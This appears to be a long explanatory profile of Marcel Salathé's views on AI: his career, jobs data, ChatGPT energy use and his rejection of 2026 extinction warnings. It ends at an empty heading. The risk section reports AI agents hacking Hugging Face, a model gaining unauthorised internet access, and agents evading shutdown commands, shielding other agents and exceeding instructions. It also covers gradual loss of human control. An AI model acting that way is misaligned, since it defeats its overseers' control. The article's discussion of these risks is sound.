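# Marcel Salathé's public views on artificial intelligence

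## Who Marcel Salathé is and how important they think AI is

Marcel Salathé is a Swiss epidemiologist, a professor at EPFL (the federal institute of technology in Lausanne) and co-director of EPFL's AI Center. Many people in Switzerland first heard of Salathé during the Covid-19 pandemic. Since then, Salathé has turned to explaining artificial intelligence (AI) to the general public in a newsletter, a podcast, a book, talks and press interviews. Salathé considers AI the most important invention in human history and believes it will not wipe us out. Many other people who rate AI that highly are also afraid of it.

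### From epidemics to machine learning

Salathé trained as a biologist at the University of Basel and then at ETH Zurich, completing a doctorate on population genetics and evolutionary biology in 2007. Salathé then spent two years at Stanford and joined Penn State University's Center for Infectious Disease Dynamics in 2010, according to RegHorizon's speaker biography, *Marcel Salathé*. Salathé moved to EPFL as an associate professor in the summer of 2015 and has headed the Digital Epidemiology Lab there.

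Digital epidemiology studies health and disease through the data that people produce with phones, sensors and social networks, whereas older methods rely on clinics and surveys. Salathé was the lead author of the 2012 paper that introduced the term. In 2010 Salathé and colleagues published a detailed map of close contacts in a high school to study how flu would spread there. A year later Salathé and Shashank Khandelwal used social media posts to gauge attitudes to vaccination and examined what those attitudes meant for outbreaks. In 2016, with Sharada Mohanty and David Hughes, Salathé applied deep learning to photographs of diseased plants. Deep learning uses many-layered neural networks, as do today's chatbots.

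Bolzern (2026), in *Schweizer KI-Professor zerpflückt die Weltuntergangs-Panik*, credits Salathé with more than a decade of AI research, and his publications support this. Most of them apply machine learning to health and food, which is different work from building the largest models or studying how such models go wrong.

In 2016 Salathé founded the EPFL Extension School, which offers online courses in digital technology, and was its academic director for five years. Salathé also started the Applied Machine Learning Days, a conference on uses of machine learning in every field, which RegHorizon describes as one of the largest of its kind in Europe. Salathé also co-founded AIcrowd, a platform where data scientists work on AI problems that others have posted.

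In the first year of the Covid pandemic, the Swiss media quoted Salathé more often than any other scientist. Salathé sat on the national Covid science task force, led its expert group on digital epidemiology, and chaired the steering committee of the national research programme on the disease. Salathé also led the development of SwissCovid, the federal contact-tracing app, and had helped to develop the design it used, DP-3T ("decentralized privacy-preserving proximity tracing"). Each phone sends out random codes over Bluetooth and stores the codes it picks up from phones nearby. If a user tests positive and agrees to share the result, the other phones can check whether they have stored that user's codes. Because this matching happens on the phones, no central database has to record who met whom. According to RegHorizon, Apple and Google built their own exposure-notification system on the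 DP-3T group's work.

Salathé took up AI as a public subject later than as a research subject. Avis d'experts' *Marcel Salathé*, a list of media appearances, has twelve entries between April 2016 and January 2026. Seven are about Covid, and only two have AI in the headline, one from June 2017 and one from October 2025. In 2017 Salathé already assumed that AI would change the nature of work, and thought it more fundamental to ask who owns the AI. Salathé argued that outsiders have to be able to check a system for bias and deliberate misinformation, which they can't do if it is in private hands. The emphasis is different in the 2025 essays, where Salathé advises small countries to build on platforms that other people own.

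### The EPFL AI Center

EPFL opened its AI Center around the end of 2023. Rochat's announcement, *Opening of the new EPFL AI Center*, is undated but refers to the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023 as recent. Salathé directs the Center with Pascal Frossard, a professor of electrical engineering who has been at EPFL since 2003 and whose research includes interpretable machine learning and image analysis. Salathé belongs to both the computer science and life sciences schools, so together the directors cover a fair part of the institute. This matters because the Center's main task is coordination.

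The Center works in three areas. In research, it aims to keep Switzerland at the forefront of both AI and its application to other sciences. In education, it coordinates AI teaching across EPFL and wants to offer short, timely courses to everyone. The third area, innovation, in practice means ties with Swiss companies and public bodies. In this area, EPFL AI Center's *Pioneering AI, transforming futures* promises "cutting-edge, neutral AI know-how". The Applied Machine Learning Days are now part of the Center too.

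The Center has grown since. In November 2026, it had more than 110 professors among its members (Machado, 2026, *Matthieu Wyart awarded ERC Synergy Grant*, on the Center's website). Its programmes included industry partnerships, a start-up track, a Geneva initiative on AI for humanitarian work and a citizens' assembly on AI. EPFL was also recruiting postdoctoral fellows for the Center in a third call, which closed on 9 November.

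Salathé runs an AI center and looks for partners and money for it, which is a reason to tell the public that AI matters enormously. The belief could just as easily have come first, since people who think AI matters enormously are the most likely to want to run an AI center. Either way, Salathé's claims about AI's importance need support beyond the job title.

### Newsletter, podcast and talks

Salathé's most regular outlet is *Engineering Prompts*, a free English-language newsletter with the motto "Figuring out the age of AI in real time". In a closing note to the newsletter's 2025 essay *AI Sovereignty*, Salathé promises that it will stay free to read but asks readers to take the paid version anyway, because the money goes directly to activities connected with the AI Center. Reletter's directory entry for *Engineering Prompts* lists 55 issues and describes the newsletter as weekly, though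 the four latest issues in the entry are spread over about three months of 2025. Those four cover AI sovereignty (twice), a Stanford paper on jobs for young people and the electricity that a ChatGPT request uses. The essays are short and need no technical background. Salathé argues in the first person and doesn't pose as a neutral observer, and the author's note in the Reletter entry includes the line "I'm captivated by smart machines".

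ChatGPT is the best-known product built on a large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. Most of what Salathé has written since 2025 is about these systems, and "AI" in the newsletter usually refers to them.

The EPFL AI Center produces the podcast *Inside AI*, which Salathé hosts. It is aimed at researchers, people in industry and the "tech-curious". The podcast has 18 episodes, ten in the first season and eight in the second. Ten of the 18 have guests from companies or investment firms, and the other eight have academics. In autumn 2025, during the second season, Salathé spoke with the researchers behind Apertus, a Swiss open language model that had just been released.

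It would be a mistake to read the podcast as a catalogue of Salathé's opinions. The views in it belong mainly to the guests:

- Andreas Goeldi, an investor, talks about an overheated AI market and the trouble ahead for entry-level jobs.
- Nicholas Christakis suggests that an AI assistant should perhaps have flaws on purpose.
- Bob West, an EPFL professor who co-founded the Applied Machine Learning Days, discusses how persuasive language models are and what could go wrong if AI starts to improve itself.

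Salathé may agree with any of this, but hosting a guest doesn't show that he does. The Apertus researchers, for example, came to discuss the stakes of "sovereign AI", a goal described in Salathé's own newsletter as an illusion for nearly every country. The episode on learning with the EPFL specialists Patrick Jermann and Francesco Mondada is harder to classify, because the EPFL AI Center attributes its conclusions to all three speakers. One of those conclusions is that real learning still takes effort and contact with other people.

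Salathé gives his own opinions in the newsletter, the book, the interviews and the talks. He often draws on the talks in his writing, and the sovereignty essay grew out of one at the Swiss Software Festival. The interviews reach people who would not subscribe to a newsletter on AI. World Radio Switzerland's *Prof. Marcel Salathé*, a half-hour conversation broadcast on 2 June 2025, was for English speakers in the country and covered jobs, good ways to use AI, and how to teach children and grandchildren. Blick, which published Bolzern's article in September 2026, is a tabloid widely read in German-speaking Switzerland.

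### The book and its central claim

Salathé's fullest statement for lay readers is a book, *Kompass Künstliche Intelligenz* ("Compass Artificial Intelligence"), which the Swiss publisher Wörterseh published in German in 2025. A French translation followed. Its subtitle calls it a travel guide through a world in crazy times. The book explains how AI works, how far it has already entered daily life, and what difficulties and opportunities lie ahead. It also discusses how people can keep control while the world changes faster than ever, and how they can use the new possibilities without letting AI dominate them.

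Salathé says it is no exaggeration to call AI "the most important invention in the history of mankind". The publisher's description of his book *Kompass Künstliche Intelligenz* outlines a case for this view. According to the publisher, people are for the first time creating an intelligence whose abilities come astonishingly close to their own in many fields. Because the same technology writes, speaks and recognises images, it is spreading quickly into one area of life after another, and the consequences are only beginning to show. The publisher therefore calls this "the greatest technological revolution of all time".

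The point about speed holds up well, and if anything the wording of 2025 now looks cautious. In the podcast's second season, Aldo Podestà, the founder of the company Giotto.ai, explained how its small system had reached first place on the leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which memorised answers are of little use, with a score of 23.19%. Large models soon scored several times higher. The comparison doesn't measure progress cleanly, because Podestà's system had only about 200 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a tiny fraction of what the largest models have, but the gap is still very large for so short a time.

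AI also has a wide range of uses. Salathé's podcast guests use it to design proteins, study cancer, check job applicants' backgrounds, answer e-mail and support doctors in humanitarian work. But this range alone doesn't make AI the most important technology. In the episode with West, AI is described as a "general-purpose technology", a term that economists also apply to the steam engine and electricity. The term puts AI in the same category as these major technologies, but doesn't establish whether it is more important than they are.

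The argument therefore rests mainly on novelty, but AI could be unlike every earlier invention without being more important than all of them. The missing step is that human intelligence produced all the others, from writing to vaccines. If a machine can supply intelligence, it can help produce the next inventions too, and its importance then includes theirs. This is a strong argument, but it is also a forecast, because it depends on discoveries that AI has yet to make and on people using them.

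It is also hard to say how much credit AI deserves, because it could not exist without electricity, computers and an enormous stock of written text. If we credit an invention with everything later built on it, writing deserves more credit than AI, because AI itself depends on writing. If we count only what each adds itself, AI has had just a few years to contribute, while writing has had several thousand. Salathé's claim is premature if it describes what AI has already done, but easier to defend as a prediction about where AI is heading.

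Pascal Couchepin, a former member of the Swiss federal government, seems to have had a similar reaction. In *How do you keep up with AI?*, a column on the French edition, Couchepin (2026) finds the book readable and helpful in forming an opinion, and says that Salathé makes the claim about the most important invention "with conviction – and perhaps a little temerity". This mild doubt carries some weight because most of the other published praise consists of endorsements that help to sell the book. The endorsers include Patrick Aebischer and Martin Vetterli, both former presidents of EPFL, and Daniel Borel, the founder of Logitech, who expects AI's influence on society to be gigantic. Their endorsements show that other prominent people in Swiss science and business, some of them close colleagues of Salathé, share his estimate, but they don't test whether it is right.

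The claim doesn't depend on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. An invention could change history without reaching that level. Many people who expect superintelligence connect it with existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Salathé mainly links AI's importance to its benefits, and told Bolzern in September 2026 that people will live longer thanks to its role in health care.

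## What Salathé says about jobs, learning and energy use

Salathé expects AI to change history, but he is wary of large claims about what it has done so far. In the newsletter, he has questioned whether AI is already destroying jobs for young people and worked out how much electricity a question to ChatGPT takes. On the podcast, he has asked why people should still learn things a machine can do.

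### The Stanford study of young workers

In August 2025 three Stanford economists, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of American employment since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. They used payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million workers at tens of thousands of firms (Nurski, 2025, *Is AI Leaving Young Workers Behind?*). They sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, then tracked employment in each group by age.

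For people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. The economists adjusted this figure for anything that affected a whole firm, so a company's bad year could not produce the result by itself. In absolute terms, the number of young people in the most exposed jobs fell by about 6%, according to TechRadar's *AI could already be stealing jobs from young US workers*, while employment of people aged 35 to 49 rose by 6 to 9%. Employment of young software developers fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025. Young workers' employment fell more in jobs where AI takes over tasks than in jobs where it helps people do them.

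Salathé responded about a week after the study came out, in a post called *The Stanford AI Jobs Paper: It's Not What You Think*. Reletter reproduces the opening, in which Salathé writes that "the world freaked out" and lists alarmed reactions, including "Entry-level apocalypse!" and "Software developers down 20%!" The second is close to a real result, but that result applies only to the youngest developers.

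### Salathé's case for interest rates

Salathé returned to the study around January 2026, in the Engineering Prompts post *AI and jobs*. By then he put the decline at 16%, without mentioning that this figure was also relative. He based the post on a paper by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, two economists at Google. Google sells AI and would benefit if the public stopped blaming AI for unemployment. Salathé tells readers where the two work, and their argument rests on data that other economists can check.

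Their main objection is about timing. Job adverts for the most exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022 and then fell sharply. The decline was about six months old when ChatGPT appeared in November, so ChatGPT can hardly have started it. In Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet make a similar point about the payroll data. In software development and customer service, the two occupations that the Stanford economists use as their main examples, almost half of the decline among young workers had happened by June 2023. Companies had then had only seven months since ChatGPT's release to reorganise their work around it.

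Salathé finds rising interest rates a more plausible explanation. The US Federal Reserve started raising them in March 2022, just as job adverts began to fall. About 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations are in technology, finance and professional services, compared with 2% of those in the least exposed. Salathé argues that these industries cut hiring first when borrowing gets expensive.

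He adds two checks from the Google paper. During Covid, before ChatGPT existed, adverts for the most exposed occupations also fell more steeply than others. This shows that such jobs can decline quickly without AI, though not that they did so again after 2022. The second check is more demanding because, if AI were replacing beginners, adverts for junior positions should have fallen faster than adverts for senior ones. The two fell roughly in parallel.

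However, job adverts don't show who gets hired. A company can advertise a junior position and hire someone with five years' experience, and the numbers of young and older workers on payrolls did diverge within the same occupations. A reader of Engineering Prompts pointed Salathé to a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger, who used LinkedIn profiles and job adverts and did find a difference between junior and senior positions. Salathé replied that none of these studies, including the one he prefers, can establish a cause, and that the effects of AI may come later.

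The Stanford economists accept the point about causes. "This is not a causal test", one of them told Thompson in the interview *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*. So Salathé is partly disagreeing with the headlines, and he is right to. He and the Stanford group still disagree about which explanation is more likely.

### What the data of 2026 added

The Stanford group replied to the interest-rate argument on 9 February 2026. They split occupations into those more and less exposed to interest rates and charted young people's employment in each (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). They called the charts "suggestive" of a link with AI, but repeated that several factors, not AI alone, lay behind the fall in employment among young developers.

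Brynjolfsson gave a stronger answer in June, in an interview with Fortune (2026). The occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, are among the least exposed to AI. If expensive borrowing were the main cause, young builders should have suffered more than young programmers. The gap also remained when he excluded the entire technology industry. This is a serious problem for Salathé's explanation, which relies heavily on that industry, although finance and professional services could still account for some of the effect.

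In August the group published a revision with data up to June 2026. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% since November 2022 in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. That leaves the exposed groups about 19% behind the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The earlier 13% included the adjustment for events at individual firms, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but the lab says the gap has widened. The Federal Reserve began cutting interest rates in September 2024. If high rates had caused the gap, it should have started to close by now, unless hiring reacts very slowly.

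A study by researchers at MIT and EPFL (Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, 2026) found that early-career employment shrank after 2022 in both the United States and the European Union, and shrank more in occupations more exposed to AI. This makes a purely American cause unlikely, but it doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates, because the European Central Bank also raised its rates in 2022.

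Other evidence supports Salathé's calmer view of the job market as a whole. Stanford (2026) quotes the economist Erika McEntarfer, who said in March that unemployment was rising "much more slowly" in the most exposed occupations than elsewhere. She added that recent weakness in hiring had mostly affected manual jobs. Both findings can be true, since a graduate who never gets a first programming job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), concludes that AI's effect on total employment is probably small, but that it may be part of the reason new graduates are struggling.

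Salathé ended his post with the line "Sometimes a downturn is just a downturn." That was a reasonable guess in January 2026, but it is less convincing now. His advice to keep watching job adverts, employment, wages and the tasks within each job has held up better. He never ruled out that AI would affect entry-level work.

### What people should still learn

Beginners learn much of a trade by doing its simpler tasks. If AI takes those over, schools and universities have more to teach, and students have more reason to ask why they should bother learning. According to the EPFL AI Center, Salathé discussed this in the podcast episode with Jermann and Mondada, drawing on experiments at EPFL and using coding and assessment as examples.

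Coding shows why learning still takes effort, as the three concluded. A student who asks a chatbot for a program gets one that works, often within seconds, but skips the part where beginners learn, finding out why their own version doesn't work. Assessment also gets harder, because teachers can no longer treat a working program as fair evidence that the student understood it.

Another episode of the podcast makes the case for learning less obvious. Stef van Grieken, who runs the protein-design company Cradle, discussed software that, according to the episode's description, has let interns with no background in biology outperform the solutions of large drug companies. If that is right, people can do valuable work in a field without first spending years studying it. Salathé and his guests could still be right, because getting a good result is different from understanding it, and someone still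 has to choose the problem and notice when a result makes no sense. But their conclusion that "we still need to learn" is too general to help a student choose a subject, and is more useful on the question of how people learn.

Salathé doesn't advise people to stay away from AI. He writes that he enjoys using smart machines to enrich his life, and his interview with World Radio Switzerland also covered good ways to use AI. This is consistent with the podcast if people use AI when they need the result of a task and do the task themselves when they need the practice.

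### The electricity behind a ChatGPT request

For a long time, the usual figure for one ChatGPT request was about 3 watt-hours, ten times that of a Google search. Salathé spent several months of 2025 reading sources and papers to estimate the energy used by a simple text-only request. The title of his resulting post, from about June, gives a figure of roughly 0.34 watt-hours.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the same number for ChatGPT's "average query" in a blog post of 10 June (quoted in Willison, 2025). It is not clear whether Salathé's estimate came before or after Altman's statement, so the match can't count as independent confirmation. Altman's number is also hard to check. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomes having a number but points out that the statement leaves out a lot.

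Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) provides better support. In February, four months before Altman's post, this research group estimated that a typical request uses 0.3 watt-hours and published its assumptions. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token requires a large calculation. The energy used therefore depends on the length of the text, the size of the model and the efficiency of the chips.

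The older estimate, by Alex de Vries, was higher because it assumed 175 billion parameters, an earlier generation of Nvidia chips, and 2,000 tokens of output (about 1,500 words). Epoch AI assumed 100 billion active parameters (those the model uses for each token), newer chips and much shorter answers. Answer length made the most difference. Few people get a 1,500-word reply to an ordinary question, so the lower figure is more realistic for the kind of request Salathé had in mind.

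Someone who sends 20 such requests a day sends 7,300 a year. Those requests use about 2.5 kilowatt-hours at 0.34 watt-hours each, or about 22 kilowatt-hours at the older figure of 3 watt-hours. Willison cites an estimate that an hour of Netflix used up to 0.24 kilowatt-hours in 2019. At that rate, a year of requests uses as much electricity as about ten hours of streaming, or about 90 hours at the older figure. Neither is a large amount for one person.

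These numbers leave out the energy used to train the model. Masley, in *What's the full "hidden" climate cost of a ChatGPT prompt?*, estimates that training takes about 40% of the energy used for AI in the United States, and therefore raises the estimate for a request from 0.3 to 0.5 watt-hours. The year's total would then be about 3.7 kilowatt-hours. This correction is rough, since training's share for ChatGPT alone could be quite different, but it doesn't change the conclusion for an individual.

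Longer tasks use more energy. Epoch AI estimates that a request with 10,000 tokens of input takes about 2.5 watt-hours, and one with 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a book, takes almost 40. AI agents use still more because they work in many steps and read files and their own earlier work. Willison cites a heavy user of Claude Code, a programming agent, who estimated that his daily use equals 4,400 typical requests. At 0.34 watt-hours each, that is about 1.5 kilowatt-hours a day, or roughly one run of a dishwasher. Over a year of daily use, that would be about 550 kilowatt-hours, 220 times as much as the person who asks 20 questions a day uses.

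Energy use also depends on the model. Altman didn't say which models the average covered, and two months later OpenAI released GPT-5. Outside estimates put its consumption at up to 8.6 times that of GPT-4, according to BGR's *How Much Energy Does Each ChatGPT Prompt Really Use?* If 0.34 watt-hours was right for the older model, the highest estimate implies 2.9 for GPT-5, almost exactly the figure Epoch AI had just corrected. Salathé's number therefore needs its date and his qualification, "simple, text-only", whenever someone quotes it.

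It is also a poor guide to the total demand of data centres. A billion requests a day at 0.34 watt-hours would need a constant supply of about 14 megawatts, but companies also build data centres for training, agents, images and video, and for customers they don't have yet. Willison describes how Hannah Ritchie, the head of research at Our World in Data, looked at the numbers and stopped worrying about individual use. He also gives the usual reply, that individuals together create the demand behind the investment.

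In *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact*, Joshi objects to how companies publish such figures, which he calls "curated nuggets". The criticism is fair when a company answers a question about its total consumption with a small per-request figure. It applies less to Salathé, who has discussed the wider problem in its own right. In the podcast's first season, he talked to Babak Falsafi, an EPFL professor who works on data centres, about growing demand for power, the difficulty of cooling chips, and what countries can do about both.

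## Whether AI could wipe out humanity, and why company leaders say so

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and explained why on X. He had worked there on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, and before that at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build systems that can improve themselves, according to MercoPress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI “could kill us all”* (2026). He wrote that the people developing AI seriously believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Bolzern reported that the post had 170 million views within a week.

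Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what their developers intend, backed him. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10% and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling a superintelligence (Lichtenberg, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026). He also called the current risk "low" (Holyrood, *Researchers warn AI ‘could kill us all’*, 2026). He worries about future systems that improve themselves.

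Then the heads of AI companies joined in. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development, citing an incident that summer in which OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed that development was moving too fast.

Salathé replied in two Swiss newspapers. On 14 September he told Blick that we will all die one day, but not because of AI. Two days later the Tages-Anzeiger published a longer interview, which the news agency ATS summarised in Italian. In the summary, published by TicinoNews as *«Moriremo tutti, ma non a causa dell'IA»* (2026), Salathé answers "Basically, yes" when asked whether the existential risk is zero, and adds that as a scientist he should never say 0%.

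He gives four reasons for dismissing the warnings:

1. Probabilities such as 10% are random numbers, and it is irresponsible to publish them.
2. Company leaders who call for a slowdown and keep building are absurd.
3. These leaders want rules that protect their investments from competitors.
4. AI will lengthen our lives through medicine.

The two points about company leaders concern their behaviour and motives. Salathé could be completely right about both without AI being any safer.

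### Where the 10% comes from

Salathé says there is no evidence for figures like Hubinger's. Thilo Hagendorff, who leads an AI safety research group at the University of Stuttgart, agrees. He calls such numbers false precision, because no method leads to 10% and no data support it. His comments appear in *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026), a set of statements that the Science Media Center Germany collected from nine researchers. Jascha Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, according to Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026).

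But a lack of evidence counts against every estimate, including Salathé's. An insurer can count how many houses burned down last year, but nobody can count past extinctions of humanity. Hubinger's 10% and Salathé's "basically zero" therefore only describe how strongly each of them expects extinction. Salathé's answer is better founded only if he has a reason to think that things will go well.

For AI to kill everyone within ten years, three things have to happen. Someone has to build a system that far outperforms us, people have to lose control of it, and it has to kill everyone. Suppose the first step has a 50% chance, the second a 40% chance if the first happens, and the third a 50% chance if both do. The overall chance is then 10%. With 5% at every step, it is 1 in 8,000, which is close to what most people would call basically zero. These numbers are invented, but getting such a low result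 requires strong assumptions. Someone who gives the first step a 50% chance, for example, has to believe there is only a 1 in 4,000 chance that the other two follow.

One could argue for low odds at any of these steps. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), Vermeer addresses the last step, arguing that killing every human would be much harder than people assume. Salathé makes no such argument in the ATS report, where he talks mostly about the people who are afraid. Coxon's warning reminds him of a "death cult", and he names Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as one of its leaders. It worries him that these people seem to believe what they say, for example when they regret that their daughter won't live a full life.

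He also suspects that some people in AI have a god complex and hugely overrate their own work. This could be a reason to doubt their warnings, because a technology that is weaker than its makers think is probably also less dangerous. But Salathé would find it hard to argue this, because he calls AI the most important invention in human history.

Someone who honestly sees a one in ten chance that everyone will die would be more irresponsible to keep quiet about it than to say so. The Lucerne ethicist Peter G. Kirchschlaeger had told the same newspaper nine days earlier that warning about AI is not scaremongering, according to the University of Lucerne's *Where's the 'AI' Greta?* (2026). Salathé's complaint is more convincing as an objection to the form of the warning, because a percentage sounds like a measurement and few of the millions who read it will have known that it was one person's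 judgement.

### Two experts who also reject the number

Michael I. Jordan is a machine learning pioneer who taught at Berkeley and now works in Paris. In Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for the French newspaper Libération, he calls superintelligence a science-fiction term and describes appeals for a slowdown as "theater". He agrees with Salathé about nearly everything to do with the companies, but unlike Salathé he also criticises the reasoning behind the fear that AI could wipe out humanity.

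Jordan addresses the version of the argument made by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. As Jordan describes it, Hinton believes that we understand how the brain works and can rebuild it in silicon. We could then make as many copies as we like and combine what they learn, and the result would grow exponentially into a superintelligence. Jordan finds none of these steps credible, which goes too far, since companies already run many copies of the same model at once. His doubt about whether we understand the brain is more serious, but Hinton's conclusion may not depend on that step, because a machine could outperform us without working as we do, as chess programs have for decades.

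Jordan's scepticism is also more consistent than Salathé's. Jordan published an essay in 2019 subtitled "The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet", and he still thinks the big AI companies' products don't justify what they spend. He expects less from AI, both good and bad. Salathé expects AI to be enormously powerful but to pose almost no existential danger, so he needs an additional reason to believe that people will stay in control.

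Jordan does not excuse the companies either. He attributes the Hugging Face hack mainly to bad engineering, saying that OpenAI let its agents act freely and even encouraged them. He says chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how bad they get.

Hagendorff sees the same incident as typical. He says that agents in experiments already get around shutdown commands, protect other agents from being switched off and pursue goals beyond their instructions. He expects a chain of small incidents, with people giving up a little more control each time until they have neither the time nor the technical means to take it back. He considers a sudden takeover unlikely. In its summary of all nine statements, the Science Media Center says the risks are real but hardly measurable.

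Existential risk includes a permanent loss of control, which need not kill anyone. Nothing Salathé says about extinction rules this out, which is a problem for his "basically, yes". His position is easier to defend if he means only the near future. *Experten halten KI-Auslöschungsszenario für unrealistisch* (2026) reports that several experts told a German news agency in the same week that AI running out of control is not a realistic scenario at present. Hubinger, who called the current risk low, could agree with that.

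### The Roche comparison

In his best-known argument from the interview, Salathé compares the heads of AI companies to a hypothetical head of the Swiss drug company Roche who demands a slowdown in drug development, does nothing about it and goes on making medicines. He says people would rightly think the Roche head had lost his mind, yet everyone finds it normal when the heads of AI companies do the same.

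The comparison leaves out what competitors do. If two companies both believe the race is dangerous and both slow down, the danger falls and neither falls behind. If only one slows down, it loses customers and investors but barely delays the dangerous system, which its rival builds instead. Each company is better off racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both slow down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A company leader in this position can ask for rules that bind everyone and still keep building, without contradicting himself. Amodei describes the situation similarly. According to Quartz, he wrote in an essay that the "trap" is the trillions of dollars at stake.

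Roche is also a strange choice, because the law already slows it down. Roche and its competitors can't sell a new drug until they have tested it in trials and a regulator has approved it, so a Roche chief has no need to ask for such rules. If those rules didn't exist, a chief who sold untested drugs and asked the government to make trials compulsory for everyone would look much less mad.

Still, the dilemma explains why the leaders keep building but doesn't excuse them. They chose to enter the race, and a company with a comfortable lead could give up some of it without falling behind. Someone who believes that his work may kill everyone can also leave, as Coxon did. By the logic of the Roche comparison, Coxon is the one person in the story who behaved sensibly, but Salathé compared his warning to a cult. Jordan is also suspicious of such exits, because people who leave usually keep their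 stock options.

Two events at OpenAI, one before the interview and one after it, bear on the claim that the leaders do nothing. In August 2026, about a month before the interview, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries out tasks and receives rewards for good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). On 20 September, four days after the interview, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it resumed on 1 October and now trains such models without a live internet connection.

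So "did nothing" was too strong. But the September stop lasted 11 days and followed a failure of OpenAI's own security. A Roche chief who closed a laboratory for 11 days after a leak would not have slowed drug development much. The pauses also weaken the companies' excuse that they are caught in a prisoner's dilemma, because they show that one company can stop alone, at least briefly, and survive. The excuse is a good one only for pauses long enough to let a rival catch up, and no company has tried one that long.

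### Who gains from the warnings

If the leaders aren't mad, they may have something to gain. Salathé says that they want to protect their "incredible" investments, and that regulatory barriers would hinder new competitors. This is regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to protect themselves. He says they will use nearly any means, and that "we simply can't trust their statements". The theme also appears in Atlantico's *L'IA va-t-elle nous tuer… ou juste laisser l'Europe sur le bas-côté ?* (November 2026).

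Salathé's example is OpenAI's stock-market listing. He says it was already clear in June that the company would postpone it until 2027, but that Altman used inflated risks to explain the delay in September. Salathé thinks this may also have served to reassure investors while cheap and capable Chinese models were putting American companies under pressure. Jordan suspects a similar motive, because a listed company has to explain every three months why it missed its targets, and "we're saving humanity" is a convenient answer.

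Amodei's proposals give a better test than his motives, because one can ask whom each of them would hurt. Hagendorff and colleagues set them out:

- Outside teams would get largely unrestricted access to development, testing and security at the leading American companies. This is a burden on the established companies themselves, and so the worst fit for Salathé's theory.
- Democracies would agree on common rules, perhaps with certificates for models that have dangerous abilities. A rich company can pay for certification more easily than a new one can, so here Salathé has a point.
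- Countries would coordinate the pace of development worldwide, with a possible stop if risks appear. Amodei would also restrict exports of AI chips to autocracies, which would hold back exactly the Chinese competitors that Salathé mentions.

Hagendorff supports the plan's general direction but thinks it contradicts itself, because Amodei wants the United States to extend its lead over China, and an arms race between nations would make a coordinated slowdown difficult. Salathé's suspicion is therefore reasonable for some of the proposals, but it doesn't explain all of them.

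Even if company leaders profit from fear of AI, the danger could still be real. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, and fire is a real danger. If we can't trust the leaders, it makes sense to ignore what they say and listen to people who have less to gain.

Quite a few people who warn about AI have no investments in it to protect. Stuart Russell has taught at Berkeley for 40 years and co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. In the interview *It's time to get rid of the CEO* (Bomke, Handelsblatt, 2026), he gives a 75% chance that the AI bubble will burst because revenues can't justify the investments. In the other 25%, he expects breakthroughs to produce systems more powerful than humans, with no solution for controlling them. Nobody trying to protect those investments would say that. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano long expected AI to develop gradually and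 safely, but now sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly and soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). His warning is weaker evidence of disinterested concern, since he announced in the same statement that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team.

The dates also don't fit the claim that the warnings were made up for investors. Bolzern points out that Hubinger has used almost the same words since 2022, when Anthropic was a start-up. In January 2026, Amodei published a 19,000-word essay warning that AI could seize power, which Semafor covered at the time. The September wave differed mainly in size. Lichtenberg compares it with Jan Leike's very similar post when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and attributes the difference partly to growing anger about data centres. He adds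 that beliefs can spread simply because people keep hearing them, which happens as easily with true warnings as with false ones.

Salathé's two explanations are in tension, because members of a cult believe what they preach, while people who inflate risks to protect their investments don't need to. The explanations can both be true if he means different people, sincere researchers and calculating bosses. But then the researchers' warnings have nothing to do with regulatory capture, and he still needs to answer what they say about the risk itself.

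### The remark of 2017

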